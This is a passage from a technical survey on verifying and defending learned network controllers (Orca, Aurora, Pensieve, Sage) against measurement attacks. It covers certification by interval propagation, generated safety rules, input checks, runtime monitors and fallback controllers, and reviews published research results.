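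In a single layer like this one, the interval is exact, since inputs of 0.45 and 0.21 give 0.69. With more layers it becomes too wide, because the method treats units as independent even when they depend on the same inputs. Suppose two units both output x, which is between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but interval propagation gives −1 to 1. Dividing the input range into 5 slices and treating each separately narrows the result to between −0.2 and 0.2, and 50 slices narrow it to between −0.02 and 0.02. If the property allowed outputs of up to 0.05 either side of zero, the method would need at least 20 slices to prove it.

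An adversarial search gives a lower bound on the worst case, while interval propagation gives an upper bound because its interval includes every output the policy can produce and some it cannot. If the interval lies within the permitted range, the policy is safe for those inputs. If it doesn't, the policy may still be safe.

### Training Orca towards a certificate

Yang, Saxena and colleagues built interval propagation into Orca's training to produce C3, the early version of Canopy. A yes-or-no verdict would be a poor training signal, because an untrained policy fails almost every time and learns nothing about whether it is getting closer. They use the share of the output interval that complies:

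- 1 if the whole interval lies within the permitted range;
- 0 if none of it does;
- otherwise, the length of the overlap divided by the length of the interval.

The unit in the example above would score about 0.95. This is not the probability that the output complies, since some values in the interval may be impossible and others common. The score is also less useful when the whole interval lies outside the permitted range, because it is 0 no matter how far outside the interval is.

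Training combines this score with Orca's usual reward:

total reward = (1 − λ)R + λR_verifier

R is the usual reward added up over time, R_verifier is the compliance score added up the same way, and λ sets how much each counts. Yang, Saxena and colleagues chose λ = 0.25. A decision with a usual reward of 0.80 and a compliance score of 0.95 would then have a combined reward of 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.95 ≈ 0.84.

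They trained separate policies for two properties. The robustness property requires that an error of up to 5% in the queuing-delay reading change the window by no more than 1%:

|π(s × (1 + η)) − π(s)| ≤ 0.01 × π(s), for every η between −0.05 and 0.05

Here π(s) is the resulting window. The requirement is strict because, by Orca's formula, a 1% change in the window corresponds to a change of only about 0.007 in the policy's output. For a window of 160 packets, the limit is 1.6 packets.

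The other property concerns performance. If the recent queuing delays were all in the top quarter of their scale, the window must not grow, and if they were all in the bottom quarter, it must not shrink. Neither rule applies to a history with medium delays or one that alternates between long and short queues.

To measure how far the trained policies complied, Yang, Saxena and colleagues ran them on the same 22 traces as in their noise test. At every step they split the relevant range of delays into 50 slices and tried to certify each one. A step counted as fully certified only if all 50 slices passed. The figures below are percentages, averaged over groups of traces:

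| Requirement | Slices certified, C3 | Slices certified, Orca | Steps fully certified, C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long queue must not enlarge the window | 54–69 | 24–44 | 50–66 |
| A short queue must not shrink the window | 67–75 | 14–43 | 62–71 |
| A 5% error must not move the window by over 1% | Up to 81 | Not given | 44–70 |

Fewer than 5% of Orca's steps were fully certified for robustness. C3 had 1.8 to 6.5 times as many fully certified steps as Orca for the performance rules.

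These results are for C3, the early version. The abstract of the later version, *Canopy*, uses the term "quantitative certification", which fits a partial result better than "certificate" alone. At least one slice lacked a robustness proof in 30% of steps on the best group of traces and 56% on the worst. An attacker with a copy of the weights could run the same calculation and concentrate the attack on those steps.

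The gap between C3 and Orca may also overstate the difference in their behaviour. An uncertified step is not necessarily a violation, and C3 was trained to do well on this calculation. Orca was not, so its intervals may be wide even where its actual outputs barely move. The noise test, in which Orca lost far more utilisation than C3, is better evidence of a real difference. So is Canopy's smaller loss when Chen and colleagues' adversary falsified the minimum RTT.

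Training of this kind, which used five slices, ran at about a fifth of Orca's speed. On recorded traces with deep buffers, the policy trained on the performance property used 7.5% less bandwidth than Orca but kept queues much shorter. Raising λ from 0.25 to 0.75 cut delays by another 42% but reduced utilisation by 10.1%. However, Orca's ordinary training seems to work against the property. Its compliance score fell as its usual reward rose, so an operator should not expect a well-trained controller to become compliant on its own.

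### Inputs outside the certified range

C3's verifier treats only the queuing delay as uncertain and takes throughput, loss and the other inputs as measured. A real disturbance rarely affects only one input. For example, if an attacker on the path holds packets back, the queuing delay and the smoothed RTT both rise, and the number of acknowledgements per interval may fall. The robustness certificate does not cover these simultaneous changes.

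The certificate is also limited by the size of the error it permits, which is 5% of the queuing delay. When that delay is 10 milliseconds, the permitted error is half a millisecond, so an attacker who delays packets by 20 milliseconds is far outside the range. When the queue is empty, the certificate permits no error. Read literally, the formula also multiplies every delay reading in the history by the same factor, although an attacker could raise one reading and leave the next unchanged.

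A wider range is possible in principle, but a policy that barely reacts to large false readings will also barely react to real changes of the same size. If its window may not move by more than 1% when the delay reading changes by 50%, it will hardly respond when the queue really does grow by 50%. This becomes a problem as soon as the false readings are as large as the changes the controller needs to notice, so certificates of this form are better suited to measurement noise than to throttling or deliberate delay.

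### From one decision to many

Most of these proofs cover a single decision, but a controller makes thousands in a row. Zangooei and colleagues argue that a proof for every input in a range covers every history that could have led to those inputs, including unlikely ones. If no input in the range can make Pensieve jump by three levels, no sequence of network events that keeps the inputs in that range can either.

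That reply is correct for harm that happens in one step, but it does not address small permitted changes that add up. C3's robustness property allows the window to be 1% too large at each decision, and Cubic then continues from the enlarged window. If the window were 1% too large every time, it would double after about 70 decisions (1.01⁷⁰ ≈ 2). In practice, the policy would probably react when the longer queue showed up in the next measurements, but the certificate does not guarantee this. Yang, Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that C3 cannot handle properties of sequences, because these require a model of how the network responds.

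Amir, Schapira and Katz used *k*-induction to prove two properties of this kind for Aurora. The method proves that a policy cannot behave badly forever by showing that it cannot do so for *k* decisions in a row from any starting point. The verifier therefore receives *k* linked copies of the network. Each observation is the previous one with the oldest measurement removed and a new one added, so consecutive copies must have the same values for the measurements they share.

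The first property is that Aurora eventually raises its rate if latency stays at its minimum and no packets are lost. The proof succeeded within seconds for *k* = 2, so in these conditions Aurora cannot go two decisions in a row without an increase. The other property is that Aurora eventually lowers its rate if latency stays low but at least half the packets are lost, as happens when a sender overwhelms a link with a tiny buffer. Proving this required *k* = 5 and took about four and a half hours.

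The first result appears to contradict *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which says that in the original whiRL study Aurora repeatedly lowered its rate in excellent conditions until it was stuck at the minimum. The proof rules this out for the network and conditions in the query. Either the observation involved a different trained copy of Aurora or a different definition of excellent conditions, or the account is mistaken.

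Both proofs assume that conditions stay constant. An attacker can vary them, for instance by dropping packets only in some intervals, and other results from whiRL 2.0 suggest that this could matter. Amir, Schapira and Katz trained several copies of Aurora to about the same reward and looked for cases in which a copy failed to slow down despite heavy loss. In some copies, this happened only when the highest recent ratio of packets sent to packets delivered was at least twice the lowest, as it would be if loss swung between zero and a half. In other copies, failure depended on how high the ratio was, not on how much it varied. This difference was not visible in the copies' training rewards.

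### Deciding what to prove

A policy can satisfy formal properties and still perform badly. One that always requests 300 kbps is perfectly robust and never lowers its bitrate when throughput rises. Zangooei and colleagues make the same point about any network with a constant output. They conclude that such properties are useful for checking a policy that already performs well, but that satisfying them does not make up for poor performance. Even a sensible property can allow harmful behaviour. For example, whiRL's rule for slow connections ruled out requests for 4,300 kbps but allowed 2,850 kbps.

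Chaudhary and colleagues propose deriving the properties from rule-based algorithms that engineers already trust. Their tool, SpecTRA, uses records of the actions two such algorithms took in many situations. It divides the space of inputs into small boxes and keeps those in which both algorithms appear often enough and at least one possible action never occurs. It then merges neighbouring boxes. Each resulting box gives a rule that, for inputs inside it, the neural network should choose one of the actions the trusted algorithms chose there.

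SpecTRA produced 30 rules for Pensieve from a buffer-based algorithm and model-predictive control. One applies when the buffer holds 4 to 5 seconds of video and the last three chunks each took roughly 3 to 9 seconds to download. It allows only 300 or 750 kbps, so a choice of 2,850 kbps, which whiRL's rule permits in similar conditions, would violate it. For Aurora, the rules come from BBR and Cubic and specify only whether the rate should rise, fall or stay the same.

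Chaudhary and colleagues compared these rules with whiRL's hand-written ones on traces they had not used to generate them. The table gives the percentage of each algorithm's observations to which some rule applied, and how often the algorithm then obeyed:

| Algorithm | Generated rules: apply | Obeyed | Hand-written rules: apply | Obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer-based | 96 | 100 | 1 | 99 |
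| Model-predictive control | 59 | 87 | 7 | 84 |
| Pensieve (three sizes) | 13–26 | 97–99 | 13–25 | 85–92 |
| BBR | 74 | 81 | 1 | 38 |
| Cubic | 79 | 79 | 7 | 42 |
| Aurora (original) | 99 | 100 | 5 | 5 |

The generated rules cover far more of the trusted algorithms' behaviour but hardly more of Pensieve's. Pensieve evidently makes most of its decisions in situations for which SpecTRA has no rule, so proving that it obeys all 30 rules would still leave those decisions unchecked.

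The congestion control results are less encouraging. BBR and Cubic broke the rules derived from their own behaviour about a fifth of the time, so a violation by Aurora is not good evidence of a fault. The hand-written rules did even worse, but the comparison is unfair to them because whiRL's properties describe sequences, and Chaudhary and colleagues had to convert them into rules for single decisions. Cubic and BBR both sometimes slow down when the network looks fine, which does no harm over a longer period.

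Chaudhary and colleagues present their rules as guidance rather than strict requirements, partly because a network that copied the older algorithms exactly could never beat them. The rules are also limited as a security check because the records come from ordinary traces, which provide little information about conditions that only an attacker would create. Where BBR responds badly to manipulated acknowledgements, a neural network that responds the same way would still satisfy a rule based on BBR.

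Another approach does without a definition of correct behaviour. Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, train several networks for the same task and use a verifier to find how far each pair can disagree:

disagreement(N₁, N₂) = the largest value of |N₁(x) − N₂(x)| for any x in the chosen range

The method repeatedly discards the quarter of the networks that disagree most with the rest, on the assumption that good policies resemble one another and bad ones fail in different ways. The test used 16 copies of Aurora that had all done well in training, where the initial sending rate was at most 1.5 times the link's bandwidth. The new range of conditions included links with shallow buffers and initial rates up to eight times the bandwidth. Nine of the copies performed poorly in simulations of these conditions. The method had discarded all nine without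 access to the simulation results, and the copy it finally selected was the best of the 16.

Amir, Maayan and colleagues also tried replacing the verifier with a gradient-based search, similar to the PGD attacks on Pensieve. The search often missed the largest disagreements, and in most cases the method then selected networks that performed poorly. This gives defenders a reason to use a verifier when the network is small enough to verify. But agreement between networks is only indirect evidence of quality. Sixteen copies trained on the same simulated links may share a weakness, and an input that misleads all of them in the same way would produce no disagreement.

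## Authenticating inputs, limiting the model and falling back to rules

Even after retraining and verification, a policy will make some bad decisions. Without changing its weights, engineers can check its measurements, limit or correct its output, or hand control to a simpler fallback controller when the policy looks unreliable. The best evidence so far is for correcting the output, because researchers repeated their search for bad conditions after adding the corrections. The main experiment on switching controllers in video streaming did not include an attacker.

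### Checking the measurements

Meier and colleagues list three ways to improve a controller's inputs, each with a drawback: authenticating them, comparing several independent signals, or verifying them by active probing.

Authentication stops forged values, such as the early acknowledgements that made BBR speed up. QUIC connections already have it. Meier and colleagues point out that adding it elsewhere requires changing widely used protocols, and that programmable switches lack the necessary cryptographic operations.

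However, authentication cannot stop an on-path attacker from causing real delay or loss. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) describes the same problem in mobile networks, where learned controllers can use reports from phones to balance the load between cells. A phone can truthfully report radio conditions that its owner has deliberately caused. The report passes every cryptographic check, so the controller reacts to conditions the attacker chose.

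Comparing measurements can expose false values that carry a valid signature. A video player can multiply the throughput reading by the download time and compare the result with the chunk's known size. That would expose the false 3 Mbps reading in the earlier example. This check takes almost no computation, but it won't catch throttling, because the measurements are still consistent when the connection really is slow.

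Meier and colleagues warn that some applications have no second signal to compare with the first, and that even when there is one, it is hard to know whether an attacker can manipulate both. This problem is severe for congestion controllers because a sender works out delay, loss and delivery rate from the same acknowledgements, so a dishonest receiver can falsify all three consistently.

Al-Eryani's analysis shows how many measurements a safety monitor needs when an attacker can falsify some of them. Suppose three independent instruments measure the same RTT and report 40, 40 and 80 milliseconds. If at most one reading is false, the RTT is 40 milliseconds. With only two readings, 40 and 80, nobody can tell which is false. Tolerating two false readings requires at least five instruments, because four could split evenly. In general, if an attacker controls *q* measurements, those left after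 removing any 2*q* must still determine the answer. Al-Eryani proves a version of this condition for systems that change over time, assuming noiseless measurements and a monitor that intervenes only when it has to.

Extra measurements help much more when the attacker cannot falsify them. In Al-Eryani's model of six mobile cells in a ring, adding three trusted counters inside the base stations raised the number of false measurements the monitor could tolerate from two to six, enough to cover every measurement derived from phones. Meier and colleagues suggest a comparable check for Blink, which reroutes traffic when many connections resend packets. Blink could use the RTTs of many connections to estimate when resent packets should appear after a real failure. An attacker would need to know the RTTs of other people's connections to imitate that pattern.

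Active probing means sending a test whose result the controller can check. For example, a QUIC sender can skip packet numbers to catch dishonest receivers. Other probes measure the path again, which takes time. On a path with a 40-millisecond RTT, Sage, which acts every 10 milliseconds, would make four decisions before the result arrived. Pensieve chooses only once per four-second chunk, so it could wait. Meier and colleagues note that an attacker on the path could divert traffic in RON, a network that reroutes around poor connections, by delaying or dropping its probes. An attacker who recognises probes could also let them through and slow everything else, so probes need to look like ordinary traffic.

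### Limiting a single decision

A designer can also limit how much damage a wrong output does. Orca's formula lets the policy multiply Cubic's window by between one quarter and four, so a window of 100 packets can become anything from 25 to 400.

The limit is much weaker when the policy repeats its choice, because Cubic continues from the window the policy just set. If Cubic changes the window little between decisions, cutting it to a quarter three times takes it from 100 packets to 25, then 6, then fewer than 2. If the policy keeps raising the window, the buffer eventually overflows and Cubic cuts the window, but the policy can then quadruple what remains.

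A policy can also do serious harm without extreme outputs. Orca's policy stayed within its limits on the trace where Yang, Saxena and colleagues saw it repeatedly override Cubic's larger window. The sending rate still stayed low for a long time, and the researchers conclude that Orca may fail to recover once it enters such a state.

Limiting a controller to small rate changes slows the damage. Aurora changes its rate by about 2.5% per decision, so it would need 28 consecutive reductions to halve it. If each decision covered 40 milliseconds, that would take just over a second, whereas Orca can halve its rate in one decision. The extra time is useful if a separate monitor can intervene. But small steps also slow the response to real changes in bandwidth, and fast responses seem to be partly why Orca did well on several of Chen and colleagues' hostile traces. A limit on the total change over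 several decisions would preserve some of that speed while preventing repeated cuts from compounding.

### Rules that correct the policy

A fixed limit treats every situation alike. Hè and colleagues built REGUARD, which changes the output only in situations where the policy has previously done badly. It works as follows:

1. Search for network conditions in which the policy does much worse than the best of several reference controllers.
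2. Compare their decisions and label each risky observation "back off" or "push harder". If the comparison is unclear, leave the policy's decision alone.
3. Turn the labels into rules with simple thresholds, such as a loss rate above the 95th percentile of its normal values.
4. While the controller is running, check the current observation against the rules and, if one applies, move the output by a limited amount.

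For Sage, the correction is a fixed step up or down within the policy's usual range. The first set of rules removed 80% of the performance gap on Sage's worst conditions and 85% on Pensieve's. Performance on ordinary traces improved slightly, whereas retraining had made Sage much worse on them.

Hè and colleagues then searched for new bad conditions with the rules in place, wrote a new set of rules from all the examples so far, and repeated the process. After three rounds, the average gap their search found for Sage had fallen from 63.8% to 3.8%, close to the 1.7% on ordinary traces. For Pensieve, it fell from 4.84 to 1.24 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 1.09 on ordinary traces. These results are stronger evidence than a test on old attacks would be, although a different search might still find larger gaps.

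The rules are also fast enough to use. They increased Sage's computing time from 41% to at most 50% of its 10-millisecond interval, adding less than a millisecond.

The rules' main weakness is that they use the same observation as the policy. The search changed real network conditions, so every reading was accurate. If an attacker falsified the readings instead, the rules might fail to apply when needed, or apply when they shouldn't. A "push harder" rule that corrects Sage's overreaction to random loss could do harm if false readings made a congested link look lossy but otherwise idle. The fixed step limits each mistaken correction, but these can also add up. The tests didn't cover fairness between several flows, which remains future work.

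In *SafeLink-Agent*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied a similar approach to video and tested it on recorded Starlink connections. An auditor checks each bitrate the policy requests and replaces any that breaks a safety rule. A large language model proposes changes to the auditor, and the system adopts only those that perform well in replays of recorded sessions. The table shows results for the version that adapts its rule to the buffer and the state of the link. Comyco is another learned ABR algorithm, trained partly by imitation.

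| Policy | Sessions with over 10 s of stalling, without auditor (%) | With auditor (%) | Requests changed (%) | Change in QoE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | 44.5 | 10.1 | 21.9 | +2.5 |
| SABR | 38.5 | 11.0 | 12.5 | −2.3 |
| Comyco | 34.1 | 8.2 | 9.6 | −3.1 |

Bad sessions became about four times rarer, and QoE changed by only a few percent. But Xie and colleagues did not test against an attacker. Any estimate of what a connection can safely carry has to rely on past downloads, so an attacker could still succeed by throttling the connection just after a large request.

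Their work also shows that a bad change can pass a weak test. A proposed patch for RobustMPC, a cautious hand-written algorithm, passed a quick check on a few traces from each of four groups. It then failed the full replay for the high-latency and low-throughput groups because 2.6% of sessions still stalled for more than 10 seconds. The quick check missed ordinary failures, and even the full replay may miss a sequence that an attacker has designed and nobody has yet recorded.

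### The supervisor proposal

In 2019 Meier and colleagues proposed a more general protection, an external supervisor, but did not build it. The protected system would report its current state, such as the congestion it measures, to the supervisor. The supervisor would use a model of plausible network states to estimate the risk that someone is feeding the system false signals, then send back the range of changes the system may make. If the signals looked suspicious, a supervisor for Orca might let the policy change Cubic's window by at most 10% instead of up to a factor of four.

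The supervisor would run separately because the model is too demanding for the switches that Meier and colleagues have in mind. This adds a delay, so the driver must either wait for approval, which slows every decision, or act immediately and risk a harmful decision taking effect before the answer arrives. Meier and colleagues leave open which decisions can safely go ahead without waiting.

They also leave open how to model plausible behaviour, which is probably the harder problem. A sudden drop from 50 to 5 Mbps is suspicious on a fixed office link but common on a mobile or satellite connection, so a model loose enough to accept normal behaviour there would also accept many attacks.

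Meier and colleagues suggest that PCC could monitor whether packets are dropped in every higher-rate interval or every lower-rate one, and that it could reduce the maximum difference between the two rates. Cutting the maximum step from 5% to 2% would shrink the swing of a 20 Mbps flow from ±1 Mbps to ±0.4 Mbps. But the flow would still be unable to find a better rate, and smaller steps would make it harder to distinguish real differences from ordinary noise.

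Monitoring would more easily catch an attacker who repeatedly drops packets only at the lower rate, because sending less should not cause more loss. An attacker who wants to keep PCC from using newly available bandwidth would instead drop packets at the higher rate. A full link also causes losses only at the higher rate, so the pattern of drops alone would not reveal the attack.

Meier and colleagues also suggest hiding the control logic or varying it over time to supplement stronger defences. For instance, if PCC unpredictably varied the length of its test intervals, an attacker would find it harder to target one.

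### Switching from Pensieve to a simpler rule

*Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* tested a complete change of controller. A monitor watched Pensieve for signs of uncertainty and switched to a buffer-based rule when they persisted. The researchers compared three signs:

- **Unfamiliar inputs.** A standard statistical method learns a boundary around the throughput patterns in the training data. At each step it receives the average and spread of the ten latest throughput values, together with the same figures from the previous few steps. Three unfamiliar results in a row trigger the switch.
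- **Disagreement about the action.** Five copies of Pensieve, trained from different random starting weights, each give probabilities for the possible bitrates. The monitor ignores the two outliers and measures how far the other three differ.
- **Disagreement about the outcome.** Five networks predict the future QoE of a single Pensieve policy, and the monitor again compares the three closest.

The experiment used six sets of network traces, two recorded on mobile networks in Norway and Belgium and four artificial. Training on one set and testing on another gave 30 mismatched pairs. To compare the three monitors fairly, the researchers adjusted the monitors' thresholds so that all of them gave the same QoE on familiar networks. That QoE was higher than the buffer-based rule's but lower than Pensieve's, because the monitors sometimes switched to the rule unnecessarily.

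The mismatched tests show why a fallback is attractive. The buffer-based rule beat Pensieve in nine of the ten tests that the paper presents in detail, where Pensieve was trained on the Belgian traces or one artificial set. Pensieve sometimes did worse than choosing bitrates at random. Across all 30 pairs, each monitor improved Pensieve's average, median and worst results.

The monitor for unfamiliar inputs performed best on average and in the worst case. The monitor that compared predicted outcomes had the best single result, because it sometimes kept Pensieve running on an unfamiliar network where Pensieve still did well. Comparing actions was the least reliable method and did worse on average than random choices. The researchers suspect that good copies of Pensieve can differ even on familiar networks, so they had to set a tolerant threshold. Amir, Maayan and colleagues had more success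 with disagreement between copies of Aurora, but they used a verifier to find the largest disagreement before deployment.

The monitors all ran quickly, taking 0.5 to 4 milliseconds per decision. Training took less than 8 seconds for the unfamiliar-input monitor, compared with about 4 hours for each outcome predictor and 8 hours for each copy of Pensieve.

### Forcing the switch

An attacker may trigger the fallback deliberately. The monitor must find three results in a row unfamiliar before it switches, but successive results share most of their data. If each throughput value comes from one chunk, a recorded-network sample covers 14 chunks, and a single throttled download stays in the monitor's input for 14 decisions. One sufficiently unusual download might therefore be enough to cause the switch. The paper describes no rule for returning to Pensieve. A permanent switch would let a short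 attack affect the rest of the session, while a quick return would let the attacker trigger the switch repeatedly.

Al-Eryani shows that better monitoring cannot fully solve this. In a simulation of the six-cell network, the attacker falsified enough measurements to make an overloaded network and a normal one produce identical readings. The monitor had to decide when to replace the learned controller. A load of 1 marks the safety limit:

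| How the monitor treated the readings | Switched at step | Highest load |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the harmless explanation | Never | 52.9 |
| Used a single best estimate | 14 | 0.77 |
| Switched as soon as the readings were ambiguous | 5 | 0.23 |
| Switched if any possible state was too close to the limit | 13 | 0.58 |

Al-Eryani recommends the last method because it keeps the system safe without switching whenever the situation is ambiguous. But an attacker who pushes the network close enough to the limit can still force the switch at will. With the monitor in place, this attack reduces performance instead of causing a safety failure.

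The size of that loss depends on the fallback. In tests by Xie and colleagues, running permanently in a cautious configuration lowered QoE by 7.8% for BOLA, a buffer-based algorithm, and by 2.4% for RobustMPC. An attacker who could only keep a player in such a mode would achieve little. The cautious choice for video is also clear, because a lower bitrate makes stalls less likely. Congestion control has no equally safe choice, because sending less can starve the user's own connection and sending more can harm everyone else on the link.

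### Attacking the fallback

The loss can be much larger if the attacker also knows how to exploit the fallback. Suppose a sender switches from Orca to Cubic whenever delays look strange. An on-path attacker could delay packets until the sender switches, then randomly drop a few percent of packets. In Mazilu and colleagues' tests, Orca coped well with random loss and Cubic did not, so the switch would make the sender more vulnerable to the dropped packets. Falling back to BBR instead would help against modest packet loss but expose the sender to false minimum RTTs, which reduced BBR's utilisation more than Orca's.

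A fallback is safer if it relies on different signals from the policy it replaces. The buffer-based rule is a good choice for Pensieve in this respect because false throughput readings don't affect it. An attacker can still influence the rule by throttling the connection to drain the buffer.

The fallback must also be able to undo the learned policy's actions. Al-Eryani requires it to have more control over the system than the policy has, and warns that a system can still be within its safety limit when it is too late to keep it there. For example, suppose a video player with 4 seconds of video in its buffer requests a four-second chunk at 4,300 kbps over a 2 Mbps connection. Playback is still running, but the download will take 8.6 seconds, and a fallback that can only choose the next chunk cannot prevent the stall. The auditors in *SafeLink-Agent* avoid this problem by checking each request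 before the player sends it.

A congestion controller can have the same problem. If the policy has cut the window from 160 packets to 6 and the fallback adds one packet per 40-millisecond round trip, recovery takes about 6 seconds. Restoring the last window that worked well would be faster, if the path has not changed since.

### Unfamiliar conditions and malicious ones

The monitors in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* detect differences from the training data, whatever the cause. They may therefore raise an alarm when a viewer moves from home broadband to a satellite link, and they may miss an attack. Mobile connections often slow down for a few seconds, so if a policy was trained on mobile traces, a slowdown that an attacker times to follow a large request may look ordinary. Changes of 5 to 10% in the throughput readings, like those in the Princeton thesis, could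 also stay within the range of the training data.

Treating an alarm as proof of an attack would produce many false accusations. Suppose one session in 10,000 is under attack, and a monitor flags 95% of attacked sessions and 5% of honest ones. It would flag about 500 honest sessions for each attacked one. That is tolerable if the service responds only by choosing a slightly more cautious bitrate, but not if it blocks the viewer. Stronger responses need evidence that ordinary network trouble cannot produce, such as an acknowledgement for a packet number that the server deliberately skipped.

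The cause also determines whether a fallback will help. If the network is merely unfamiliar, the measurements are correct and a simpler controller can use them. If an attacker has falsified the measurements, the fallback may receive the same false values as the policy, so the sender needs a source of information that the attacker cannot reach.
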